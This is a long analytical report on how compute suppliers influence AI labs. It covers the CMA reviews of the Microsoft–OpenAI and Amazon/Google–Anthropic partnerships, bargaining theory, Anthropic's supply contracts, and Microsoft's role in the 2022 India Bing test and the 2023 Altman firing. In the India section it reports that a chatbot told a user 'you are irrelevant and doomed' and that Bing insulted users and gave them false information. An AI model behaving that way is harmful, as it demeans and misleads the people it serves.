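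Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control* explains that a supplier can reach the lowest level without owning any shares. It discusses the CMA's 2024 decision on Microsoft and the French lab Mistral, in which the CMA treated computing power as a possible source of influence. Under the CMA's reasoning, the lab must depend on the supplier for compute, and that dependence must enable the supplier to materially influence the lab's commercial policy. A lab with a huge cloud bill might not meet the first condition if it could easily switch suppliers, and one that could not switch might still not meet the second if it made its own decisions.

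The CMA can review a deal that gives one company influence over another only if the target has enough UK turnover or the two companies together have at least a 25 percent share of supply of some product or service in the UK. The CMA generally has four months to refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation, counted from completion or from when the important facts became known.

### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

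The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) leaves open whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed the £70 million threshold then in force and the CMA found no product or service for which the two companies had a large enough share. It notes that Anthropic's dependence on Amazon's compute, Amazon's distribution of Anthropic's models and Amazon's right to advise management could each contribute to a finding of influence. Amazon consistently denied having any influence. Anthropic's revenue has since grown so much that it would very likely meet the turnover test in a new review.

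Two months later the CMA did answer the question for Google, finding no material influence in *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). Google had neither votes nor board seats, and Anthropic knew of no Trust member who had worked at Google. Google could consult management on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights and might want different things. The CMA also concluded that Anthropic had arranged its compute supply to avoid depending on one company. Anthropic used Amazon as its main cloud provider, sold its models through several channels and raised money from a range of investors.

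The CMA also read the companies' internal documents, so its decision is better evidence than the contracts alone. It found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google in setting its commercial policy. The two companies were in frequent contact, but mostly about technical matters. The CMA stressed that using several suppliers does not by itself rule out influence, and that more than one supplier could have influence. Its finding describes Anthropic in 2024, before Google promised up to $40 billion more.

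### Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA opened its Microsoft investigation in December 2023, soon after OpenAI's board dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy materially since 2019. The CMA still had to decide whether that influence had grown into de facto control.

Microsoft had few formal rights over OpenAI's governance, and most were ordinary investor protections. But the CMA found that Microsoft had used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert considerable influence. Even an ordinary protection could be useful in a negotiation. OpenAI told officials that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights over the planned restructuring to gain more influence. The CMA thought the way Microsoft may have used this right was consistent with a high degree of influence.

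The CMA found that compute gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure on OpenAI". Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier for years while OpenAI's needs grew rapidly. Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds, but the CMA removed the description of that conduct from the published decision for commercial confidentiality. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Microsoft was only enforcing its exclusivity or doing something more.

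Microsoft's rights over OpenAI's technology also gave it influence over OpenAI. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, but the published decision does not establish that Microsoft was the reason. The other company built its product on OpenAI's API instead. When Apple wanted to build ChatGPT into its devices, Microsoft appears to have accepted the deal.

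OpenAI's account changed during the investigation. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither influence nor control, and that OpenAI alone decided how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used these potential sources of influence. By then OpenAI was preparing to restructure and to change its compute arrangements, which gave it a reason to emphasise Microsoft's power. Earlier, it had a reason to play down that power, because a finding of control could have led to a full merger investigation.

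The CMA decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. OpenAI had found new investors and made deals that did not suit Microsoft. In January 2025, Microsoft had also given up exclusivity over most new computing capacity but kept a right of first refusal. The CMA gave particular weight to changes like this, which reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft.

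All three reviews ended without a merger finding, for different reasons:

| Partnership | Did the supplier have material influence? | Why the CMA stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | Undecided | Anthropic's UK business was too small |
| Google and Anthropic | No | No material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Yes, to a high degree | Influence dated from 2019 and had not become control |

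Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI is the clearest example of a company gaining influence over a lab without a regulator finding a merger. Microsoft gained that influence in 2019, when the CMA's merger team saw no reason to investigate because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. By 2023 it was too late to challenge that step, and only a move to a higher level of control would have counted as a new merger. The CMA found no such merger, but wrote that this did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

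### The US proposal to make Google sell its stake

In August 2024 a US federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. That November the Justice Department proposed that Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies that might compete with search, which would have included Anthropic. The department was concerned that Google could use its investments to weaken future rivals.

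Anthropic opposed the sale, telling the court in February 2025 that losing Google's investment would give OpenAI and Microsoft an advantage. In March the Justice Department dropped its proposal to force the sale and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments, citing evidence from AI companies that a ban could have unintended consequences. Mehta's remedies ruling that September left Google's stake in place.

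The dispute is weak evidence about Google's influence, because the case was about search and the court did not have to decide whether Google had affected Anthropic's decisions. It does show one difficulty with removing a supplier as an investor. A lab may want to keep the investment even if the investor is also a competitor, and a forced sale of billions of dollars in shares could make it harder for the lab to raise more money.

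### Do non-voting shares protect safety decisions?

Anthropic's share structure is a strong protection against investors trying to force a model's release. If Anthropic held back a finished model for three months of extra testing, Amazon and Google would lose some revenue from selling it, but they could not vote out the directors who had approved the delay. An investor who bought Class A shares to end the delay could not outvote the founders if they voted together, and the Trust would still choose most of the board.

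It does not protect Anthropic from its suppliers' commercial decisions. Amazon could ask for higher prices when a contract was renewed, and Google could give scarce new chips to another customer. Google could also insist on the exact terms of its funding. According to Fortune, $30 billion of the money Google promised in April 2026 depends on milestones. None of these steps requires a vote. UK merger guidance, which the CMA applied to Google, covers the similar case of a lender that could threaten to withdraw credit unless a company follows a particular policy. Officials may also consider whether a company would avoid a strategy because it expected a conflict with its investor.

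Microsoft's history with OpenAI is the best evidence that an investor with few formal rights can still have a lot of influence over a lab. The publicly described examples concern partnerships, cloud hosting and sales, and none involves a safety test or a decision to hold back a model. That is only mildly reassuring, because the CMA was investigating commercial policy and had little reason to look for pressure on safety work, and it removed many details before publication.

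There is less evidence of influence at Anthropic, but the CMA reached a conclusion only about Google, not Amazon, which was Anthropic's main cloud provider at the time. Anthropic's finances have improved a great deal since then. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to prospectus figures quoted by thezvi. That is more than four times the Google investment that depends on milestones, and Anthropic has since raised more through its listing. A threat to withhold investment would therefore hurt Anthropic much less than it would have in 2024, but a threat to withhold computing capacity could still be serious, because chips are in short supply and Anthropic could not replace them quickly even with plenty of cash.

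## Bargaining power between labs and suppliers

A supplier that wants something from a lab can threaten to charge more, deliver late or stop supplying. How much the lab has to concede depends on what each company could do without the other. Economists worked out the main ideas long before AI labs existed, in studies of industries such as car parts and coal. These studies mostly examined hold-up, in which one company makes an investment it cannot move elsewhere and its partner then demands better terms.

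### How hold-up works

Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian explained hold-up with a printing press in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). The owner of a press rents it to a publisher for $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's costs. The next-best customer would pay $3,500. Once the owner has installed the press, the publisher can cut its payment to just above $3,500, and the owner will accept because nobody else offers more. An owner who expects this will ask for a long contract before buying the press, or not buy it.

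Oliver Williamson argued in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) that competition before a deal does not protect either side afterwards. Ten suppliers may bid for a contract, but once the winner and the customer have adapted to each other, both have few alternatives. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) that no contract can cover every situation, and that the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. Ownership therefore affects who is exposed to hold-up and who is willing to invest.

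A lab exposes itself to hold-up when it tunes its code for one maker's chips. Suppose that rewriting and retesting the code for other chips would cost $200 million. When the contract ends, the supplier could charge almost $200 million more than its rivals and the lab would still lose money by switching. Storing data in one cloud adds to the cost of moving, because the lab has to copy and check the data and rebuild the security and software around it.

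A lab can solve both problems given several months and enough money. Lost capacity is harder to replace because labs order it a year or more ahead. In the meantime, the lab can rent short-term compute at a higher price. Anthropic did this in the third quarter of 2026, though it had no known dispute with a supplier. According to Sacra, its revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72, and Anthropic attributed the decline mainly to $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute. That was about half of its compute spending for the quarter, so a lot of short-term capacity was evidently available. A lab that suddenly had to replace a whole supplier would have less choice.

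Long contracts give a lab some protection. For example, neither Broadcom nor Anthropic can cancel their equipment leases unless the other defaults, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. A supplier under such a contract has most leverage when the lab wants to renew or expand, or when the contract leaves something unsettled, such as who gets scarce new chips first. In January 2026, Microsoft said it was giving scarce chips to its own products first, then to its research teams, and then to Azure customers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI*.

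### A worked example

John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) provides a simple way to estimate how a lab and a supplier will divide the value of a deal. Each company first receives the value of its outside option, the best result it could get if negotiations failed. If the two are equally skilled negotiators, they split the remaining gain evenly.

Suppose a lab and a supplier can create 100 in value together. The supplier could earn 10 from other customers, and the lab could earn 20 with other chips it can find. The deal creates a gain of 100 − 20 − 10 = 70, and each company gets half of it, or 35. The lab ends up with 20 + 35 = 55. The table compares this lab with one that already uses several suppliers, and shows what happens to the first lab when chips become scarce.

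| Situation | Lab's outside option | Supplier's outside option | Gain from the deal | Lab gets | Supplier gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 20 | 10 | 70 | 55 | 45 |
| Several suppliers | 70 | 10 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| One supplier, scarce chips | 20 | 50 | 30 | 35 | 65 |

For every point a lab adds to its outside option, it gets half a point more in the deal, even if it never uses the alternative. Scarcity improves the supplier's outside option, because the supplier can easily find another customer, and this reduces the lab's share. Scarcity would probably also weaken the outside option of the lab with several suppliers, since they would all be short of chips. If that lab's outside option fell from 70 to 40 while the supplier's rose to 50, the lab would get 45, and its lead over the lab with one supplier would shrink from 25 points to 10.

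The supplier can take its share in forms other than money, for example by accepting a lower price in return for exclusivity, early access to models or a say in when the lab releases them.

The example assumes that an outside option always affects the deal. Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky disputed this in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986). They argued that a company cannot improve its terms by threatening to take an alternative worse than the deal it would get anyway. How each company fares during the dispute matters more. If both earned nothing in that time, the lab would get 50 with one supplier, 70 with several, and 50 with one supplier and scarce chips. Using several suppliers helps the lab under either theory, but a shortage of this size hurts it less under theirs. A real lab may do worse than it would under either theory, because its customers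 can leave within days of losing service.

### Anthropic's alternatives

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that suppliers could curtail, reprice or terminate its compute, and that the interests of Amazon, Google and Microsoft "may not be fully aligned" with its own. According to Hindustan Times, the filing also says the cloud companies could favour their own models. Citing reports about a leaked filing, the news agency story *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) makes the stronger claim that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity because the cloud companies increasingly saw it as a competitor.

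Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft rose from $31.4 billion in the confidential version of its prospectus to $44.9 billion in the public one, and its commitment to Google also rose slightly. Microsoft was selling more compute to a competitor, which suggests that it was not using its leverage to restrict Anthropic's supply. A general compute shortage would explain Anthropic's difficulties without any hostility from the cloud providers.

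Anthropic's main protection against dependence on a single supplier is its ability to use four families of chips: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia's and AMD's processors. It wrote software that distributes work among them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Because Anthropic has already adapted its code to each family, it can switch more easily, which makes it harder for any one chip maker to overcharge it.

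This protection is limited because Anthropic has no compute to spare, so it cannot move work from Amazon to Google without displacing something else. Its future orders are also less evenly spread. TPUs make up just over half of the roughly $800 billion in contracts tallied by Tom's Hardware. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale* describes one of the larger Nvidia orders. 22V Research (2026), which advises investors, estimates that custom chips from Broadcom will make up more than 70 percent of Anthropic's fleet by the end of the decade. Different chip makers also depend on the same factories, and Anthropic says that the chip manufacturer TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand.

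Anthropic also depends on the clouds for nearly half of its sales, but it would not lose all of that revenue if they stopped selling Claude. Reuters reported that Anthropic contracts directly with marketplace customers and sets the prices. Some customers have also shown that they can switch. The Decoder's *AWS reportedly faces customer frustration over Anthropic usage limits* reported that users complained in 2025 about limits on Claude in Amazon's Bedrock service, and that startups including Lovable and Praxis AI began moving to Anthropic's own interface. Amazon denied that a capacity shortage caused the limits.

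A large company that buys all its software through one cloud account would find it harder to switch than a startup would. A dispute could also delay payments. At the end of 2025, cloud partners and other third parties were responsible for collecting 60 percent of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic.

### Leasing data centres directly

Anthropic is trying to reduce its dependence on cloud providers through a plan called Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power and run the buildings, while Anthropic leases the chips separately, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Under such a lease, Anthropic decides which work the chips do, so a cloud company could not move them to its own products during a shortage. In Grossman and Hart's terms, Anthropic gains control over many of the decisions that a cloud contract would leave to the provider.

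The plan also saves money, but only on part of the cost. 22V Research estimates that a building with power costs about $2 million per megawatt a year. Recent deals with the operators Nscale and Lambda cost about $16 million per megawatt, including Nvidia chips. Most of the money therefore goes to hardware, which Anthropic still has to get from a chip supplier.

Anthropic may also continue to need Google. In June 2026 the two companies were discussing a Google guarantee for Anthropic's data centre rent, according to a report by The Information summarised in CNA's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google*. Epoch AI found that Google was already backing payments by Fluidstack, which provides data centres for Anthropic. So even if Anthropic left Google's cloud, it could still be using chips that Google helped design, in buildings that lenders financed partly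 because Google backed the rent.

Anthropic Direct is evidence that dependence on suppliers has changed a lab's decision. According to UA.News, the plan is meant to reduce Anthropic's dependence on suppliers that also compete with it. Lower costs and a general shortage of compute could have led Anthropic to the same plan, so concern about depending on cloud companies may not have been decisive. A cloud company would not have asked for this change, since it moves Anthropic's spending elsewhere.

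### The SpaceX contract

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are unusual among its large contracts because either company can end them on 90 days' notice. SpaceX disclosed this term in May 2026, along with Anthropic's payments of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 (quoted in Willison, 2026; also reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). The companies then expanded the deal several times. By October its maximum value had reached $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December.

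Anthropic and SpaceX can still cancel their compute agreements, but only after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). If either company gave notice as soon as each period ended, the contracts would finish around the end of April and the end of June. SpaceX's short summary in May did not mention these periods. The later agreements may have added them, or the summary may have left them out.

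Both companies have the right to leave, but Anthropic would need longer to recover than SpaceX. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as it spent on all its compute in the third quarter of 2026. It could not get that much new long-term capacity running within 90 days. SpaceX could use the chips to train its own Grok models or, if compute were still scarce, rent them to someone else. Anthropic's position should improve during 2027, as TPUs from Broadcom and the first AMD chips arrive.

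SpaceX also has a lot to lose. An unnamed customer accounted for 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*, and Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. The finanzen.net article *Anleger der SpaceX-Aktie besorgt* puts SpaceX's capital spending at $48.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, against $13.1 billion in operating cash flow. Elon Musk, its chief executive, has said that SpaceX rents out compute at roughly the spot price, the going rate for immediate use. If so, Anthropic could use the 90-day clause to renegotiate when that rate falls, and SpaceX could do the same when it rises.

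In February, Musk called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", and three months later SpaceX rented the company a whole data centre. In November, an unconfirmed account of an analyst meeting said the contract would not run beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. Infobae found no report that either company had given notice. SpaceX could hurt Anthropic badly by exercising its right to end the contract, but there is no evidence that it has done so or that Anthropic has changed a decision because of that right.

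### What suppliers would lose

A cloud company's backlog is the value of contracts that customers have signed but that it has not yet delivered. Investors use it to judge whether the company can earn back what it spends on data centres. The investment bank Jefferies estimated how much of the three largest clouds' business came from OpenAI and Anthropic together in the second quarter of 2026, as reported in Business Today's *Who is really paying for the AI boom?*:

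| Supplier | Share of backlog | Share of cloud revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 45–50% | About 6% |
| Google | 40% | About 45% |
| Microsoft | 30–40% | About 25% |

If Amazon's cloud lost both OpenAI and Anthropic, it would keep nearly all of the revenue it had that quarter but lose about half of the future sales it has announced. Google would suffer immediately. Microsoft's dependence may have declined since January, when OpenAI alone made up 45 percent of its $625 billion backlog, but the January figure came from Microsoft and the later one is an estimate. The clouds would also lose fees for selling Claude. Parekh's *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs* quotes a report by The Information that Anthropic expected them to keep nearly $2 billion in 2026 and $6 billion in 2027.

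Smaller suppliers are more exposed to a single customer. The Next Web reported that Nscale, a British data-centre company, has $51 billion in contracted revenue, about $45 billion of it from Anthropic. Nscale had booked only about $100 million in a recent quarter.

How much a supplier would lose if a customer left depends on whether it could find another. Microsoft signed a letter of intent for Nscale's West Virginia site in March 2026 and withdrew that summer, and Anthropic then took the site. While compute is scarce, losing even a very large customer may do little more than delay a supplier.

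Equipment built for one lab is harder to rent to another customer. Amazon dedicated its Rainier campus to training and running Anthropic's models, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. UA.News reported that Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs are riskier in this respect than Nvidia chips, because fewer customers can use them. This gives Anthropic some leverage over the companies that finance its TPUs, because once they have bought the chips, they need Anthropic to keep paying.

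Because compute is scarce, suppliers can also demand long commitments to protect themselves, as Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) points out. If Anthropic spends less than $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, it has to pay the difference. That clause makes it harder for Anthropic to use Rainier as leverage, as long as Anthropic can pay. Anthropic's total commitments had reached $900.9 billion by November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

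Suppliers that own shares in a lab have a further reason to keep it in business. Amazon and Google, for example, would lose most of the value of their stakes if Anthropic failed. Fortune (2026) attributed more than half of Amazon's record profit in one quarter to Anthropic.

Google's stake in Anthropic gives it a strong reason not to ruin the company, but only a weak one not to charge it more. If Google charged Anthropic an extra $100 million and this reduced Anthropic's value by the same amount, Google's 13.7 percent stake would lose about $14 million. Google would still be $86 million better off before tax.

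### When mutual dependence restrains both sides

Williamson's 1983 article *Credible Commitments* compares some business arrangements to an exchange of hostages. Each partner puts up something it will lose if the relationship ends, so each can trust the other more. Amazon and Anthropic have this kind of arrangement. Amazon built a campus for Anthropic alone, and Anthropic promised to pay for compute even if it goes unused.

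In the bargaining model, greater mutual dependence makes a deliberate break less likely but makes any break that does happen more damaging. Suppose a lab and a supplier can again create 100 together, and each has an outside option of 40. They get 50 each, and would lose 20 in total if they broke off the relationship. If each had an outside option of only 10, they would still get 50 each, but they would lose 80 in a break, four times as much.

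The prospect of mutual harm discourages a lab and its supplier from breaking with each other, as long as both can choose whether to break and would suffer at about the same time. It gives less protection against smaller forms of pressure. A supplier that would never shut off a lab's chips might still deliver the next batch to another customer first, since it would do itself little harm and could blame the shortage. A lab could likewise place its next order elsewhere without breaking a contract. Future orders also help a lab negotiate. OpenAI's promise to buy more from Azure, for example, helped end Microsoft's right of first refusal.

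Even when a lab and its supplier depend on each other, a fall in demand can break their deal. Suppose the lab in the first row of the bargaining table agrees to pay the supplier 45, but customers then buy less AI than expected and the deal's value falls from 100 to 60. After paying, the lab keeps 15, less than the 20 it could earn elsewhere. It will ask for a lower price, and the supplier may agree if the lab can no longer afford the full price, because other customers would pay only 10. If they split the new gain equally, the supplier gets 25. If the deal's value falls below 30, the total the two could earn elsewhere, no price is acceptable to both.

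In a downturn, the outside options would probably lose value too. The International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than expected, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*: share prices would fall, companies would struggle to repay their debts, and suppliers would not receive the revenue customers had promised. Amazon's and Google's stakes would lose value just as the labs cut their orders. Nscale found a new tenant for its West Virginia site because compute was scarce, and it could not count on finding one if every lab were cutting back.

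## Microsoft's part in two OpenAI decisions, 2022 and 2023

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, made many of the companies' internal messages public. These messages and the accounts of former employees describe two episodes in unusual detail. In 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested an OpenAI model on users in India without the safety review the two companies had agreed on. In November 2023, it helped Sam Altman return as OpenAI's chief executive after the company's directors fired him. The exhibits are a partial record because Musk's side selected them to support his claims, as GeekWire noted of an early batch.

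### The Deployment Safety Board and the India test

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before release. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes how it worked. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or before either company built it into another product. The board examined files in which staff explained how they had found, measured and reduced the model's risks. Microsoft then ran a separate review of its own product. In principle, the arrangement gave OpenAI a check on Microsoft's use of its models.

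In a June 2024 New York Times article republished by NZ Herald, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said that Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. He said the board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

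In Microsoft's first response, spokesperson Frank Shaw denied that the India tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's 2023 document, which dates the joint board's procedures to 2021 and lists GPT-4 among the models the board had reviewed.

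Later accounts also contradict the denial. thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes a 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who reported that Microsoft let people in India use an early ChatGPT before finishing a mandatory safety check. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told them that the check "was kind of completely ignored". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, also says that Microsoft skipped the check, but identifies the model as GPT-4.

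A complaint on Microsoft's support forum is weaker evidence. On November 23, 2022, a user in India wrote that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had told them "you are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the exchange was genuine, but it resembled what users of the new Bing reported three months later. Microsoft said at the time that Sydney was an old codename for a feature "based on earlier models" that it had begun testing in India in late 2020. Both statements could be true if Microsoft started with older models and later switched to a new one.

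OpenAI's directors, who were separate from the joint safety board, learned of the test by chance. After a meeting in December 2022, an employee took one of them, Tasha McCauley, aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it. He had also told them that the safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Another director, Helen Toner, looked into this and found that the safety board had approved only one. OpenAI's statement in the 2024 New York Times article defended its safety record in general terms and did not address India.

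Before Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023, OpenAI warned it against rushing GPT-4 into the product, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (2023). Microsoft went ahead, then limited the length of conversations after the chatbot insulted users and gave them false information. Microsoft says that its testers and OpenAI's examined the model extensively before the preview, and that it released the product in stages so that it could fix problems early.

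An insulting chatbot does limited harm, but Microsoft and OpenAI would have relied on the same procedure for a model that could do serious harm. The India test suggested that Microsoft could skip that procedure without consequences.

The India test reaches the second grade of evidence, use, because Microsoft used its licensed access to OpenAI's technology without the agreed review. But the test was Microsoft's decision about its own product, so it is not an example of OpenAI deciding differently. Kokotajlo's claim that the safety board let the wider launch go ahead would reach the third grade only if OpenAI's representatives had wanted to stop the launch and gave way because they needed Microsoft. No published evidence establishes that, and the representatives may have thought the later version was safe enough.

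Hagey lists Altman's silence about the India episode among the reasons OpenAI's directors came to distrust him, an effect Microsoft cannot have wanted.

### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The four directors behind the decision were Toner, McCauley, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. According to Piedmont Exedra's coverage of the trial, McCauley said in a deposition that the directors' concerns were resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior leaders had brought to them.

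The table follows both companies over the next five days. Most of it comes from the court exhibits that GeekWire examined. Times are Pacific.

| Date | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, November 17 | Mira Murati, OpenAI's technology chief, warns Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman hears | The board fires Altman at noon and makes Murati interim chief. Greg Brockman, the president, and several researchers resign |
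| Saturday, November 18 | Nadella texts Altman at 7:42 a.m. that he has "one idea". At 8:25 p.m. he sends a plan for a new Microsoft subsidiary | Altman talks to the board |
| Sunday, November 19 | Nadella announces at night that Microsoft will hire Altman and key colleagues | The board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch |
| Monday, November 20 | Nadella calls for changes to OpenAI's governance | Nearly all employees sign a letter threatening to leave |
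| Tuesday, November 21 | Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, discuss board candidates with Altman by text | OpenAI announces Altman's return and a new board |

Microsoft does not seem to have known about the firing in advance. Two days later, its executives were still trying to work out why it had happened. In an email published by Internal Tech Emails, Scott gave colleagues "our best understanding of what was going on", starting with Sutskever's role.

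Microsoft's executives quickly agreed on a series of options. They would first support Murati and ask the directors to explain or reverse the decision. If that failed, they would use Microsoft's leverage to bring Altman back and replace directors. According to a person close to the discussion, this leverage included billions of dollars that Microsoft had promised OpenAI but not yet paid. The last option was to rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft. GeekWire's account of more than 200 court documents includes no threat by Microsoft to withhold the money.

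Microsoft seriously prepared for the last option. By Saturday evening its lawyers had the papers for the subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., ready to file when the state office opened on Monday. The company estimated that taking on OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, nearly twice what it had invested in OpenAI. The estimate included compensation for OpenAI shares the staff had not yet fully earned. Nadella said in a deposition that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for them to join a competitor.

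On Monday Nadella also said publicly that "surprises are bad" and signalled that Microsoft would have a bigger role in OpenAI's governance. He left open whether Microsoft would ask for a board seat (Jones, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*, 2023).

### The candidates for OpenAI's board

Altman exchanged messages with Microsoft's executives about possible directors on Tuesday while negotiating his return. The first public version of the messages had most of the names blacked out. GeekWire later published many of the names from a version the court received during Nadella's testimony.

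| Candidate | Who suggested them | Reaction at Microsoft | Joined the board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, co-founder of Sierra | Altman | No objection reported | Yes, as chair |
| Larry Summers, former US Treasury secretary | Altman | Smith called him "too risky" | Yes, until November 2025 |
| Adam D'Angelo, existing director | Altman | No objection reported | Stayed on |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella | In favour | Yes, in March 2024 |
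| Diane Greene, former head of Google Cloud | Probably Altman | Nadella and Scott opposed | No |
| Bing Gordon, former Amazon director | Scott | Nadella opposed | No |
| Belinda Johnson, former Airbnb executive | Unclear | Scott and Nadella in favour | No |
| Ursula Burns, former head of Xerox | Nadella | In favour | No |
| Anne Sweeney and Leslie Kilgore, former media executives | Smith | Smith in favour of both; Scott also backed Kilgore | No |
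| Amy Rao, Emilie Choi, Julia Hartz, Ciporra Herman, Maynard Webb and Jeff Weiner | Scott | Scott in favour | No |

Microsoft's executives seriously suggested at least eleven people and only Desmond-Hellmann joined, four months later, so Microsoft was not choosing OpenAI's board. It had more success in opposing people, since neither of the two candidates Nadella rejected joined. But Gordon had been Scott's idea, so Greene is the only possible case of Microsoft blocking someone OpenAI might have appointed. Altman asked whether one candidate, whose name the court blacked out, would be acceptable, and Nadella replied "No". By elimination, this was probably Greene, to whom Scott gave a "strong, strong no".

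Nadella testified that he objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI. This was an ordinary concern, because OpenAI's directors might see confidential information about Microsoft's technology. But Microsoft's interests differed from OpenAI's. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier at the time, and Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, might have been more willing to look for another.

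Altman proposed a final board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, and asked the Microsoft executives, "can you guys live with it?" Smith worried that the mercurial Summers would decide Altman's future. Nadella asked to call Summers that night. Nadella did not reject the plan, and OpenAI went ahead with it. Microsoft had no vote on these appointments, but Altman clearly wanted its approval before settling on the board.

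None of the directors Microsoft suggested had a background in AI safety. When Musk's lawyer asked why, Nadella said that he did not think safety was the problem and that OpenAI needed a board mature enough to make sure that it "doesn't blow up". Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced.

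### Nadella's account, Musk's account and the verdict

Testifying in May 2026, Nadella described Microsoft as an investor and customer trying to limit the damage from Altman's badly handled dismissal. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, he called the firing "amateur city" and said he never got clear answers about the reasons. He said he had tried to assure Microsoft's customers that their services would continue, and to keep Altman and Brockman from joining Google or Musk's company xAI, or starting their own company. Nadella also said that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his opinion on directors, and that the board could have ignored it.

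Musk's lawyers argued that the messages showed how much influence Microsoft had over a nonprofit in which it held no formal position. They also confronted Nadella with his remark about OpenAI in a podcast interview that "we are below them, above them and around them". Nadella replied that he had been talking about technology, and that if OpenAI collapsed, Microsoft would still have its part in the AI they were developing. Quartz reported that Musk asked jurors whether they wanted "Microsoft controlling digital superintelligence". Musk owns a competing lab, so he had his own reasons to portray the partnership as a takeover.

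Nadella was right that Microsoft had no formal power to choose directors. Its 2019 contract gave it approval rights over major changes such as mergers and restructurings, but Microsoft executive Michael Wetter testified that the company had "zero voting rights" on the board. Nadella's claim that the directors could have ignored him is less convincing, because by Tuesday they faced losing almost the whole workforce, which Microsoft had publicly offered to hire.

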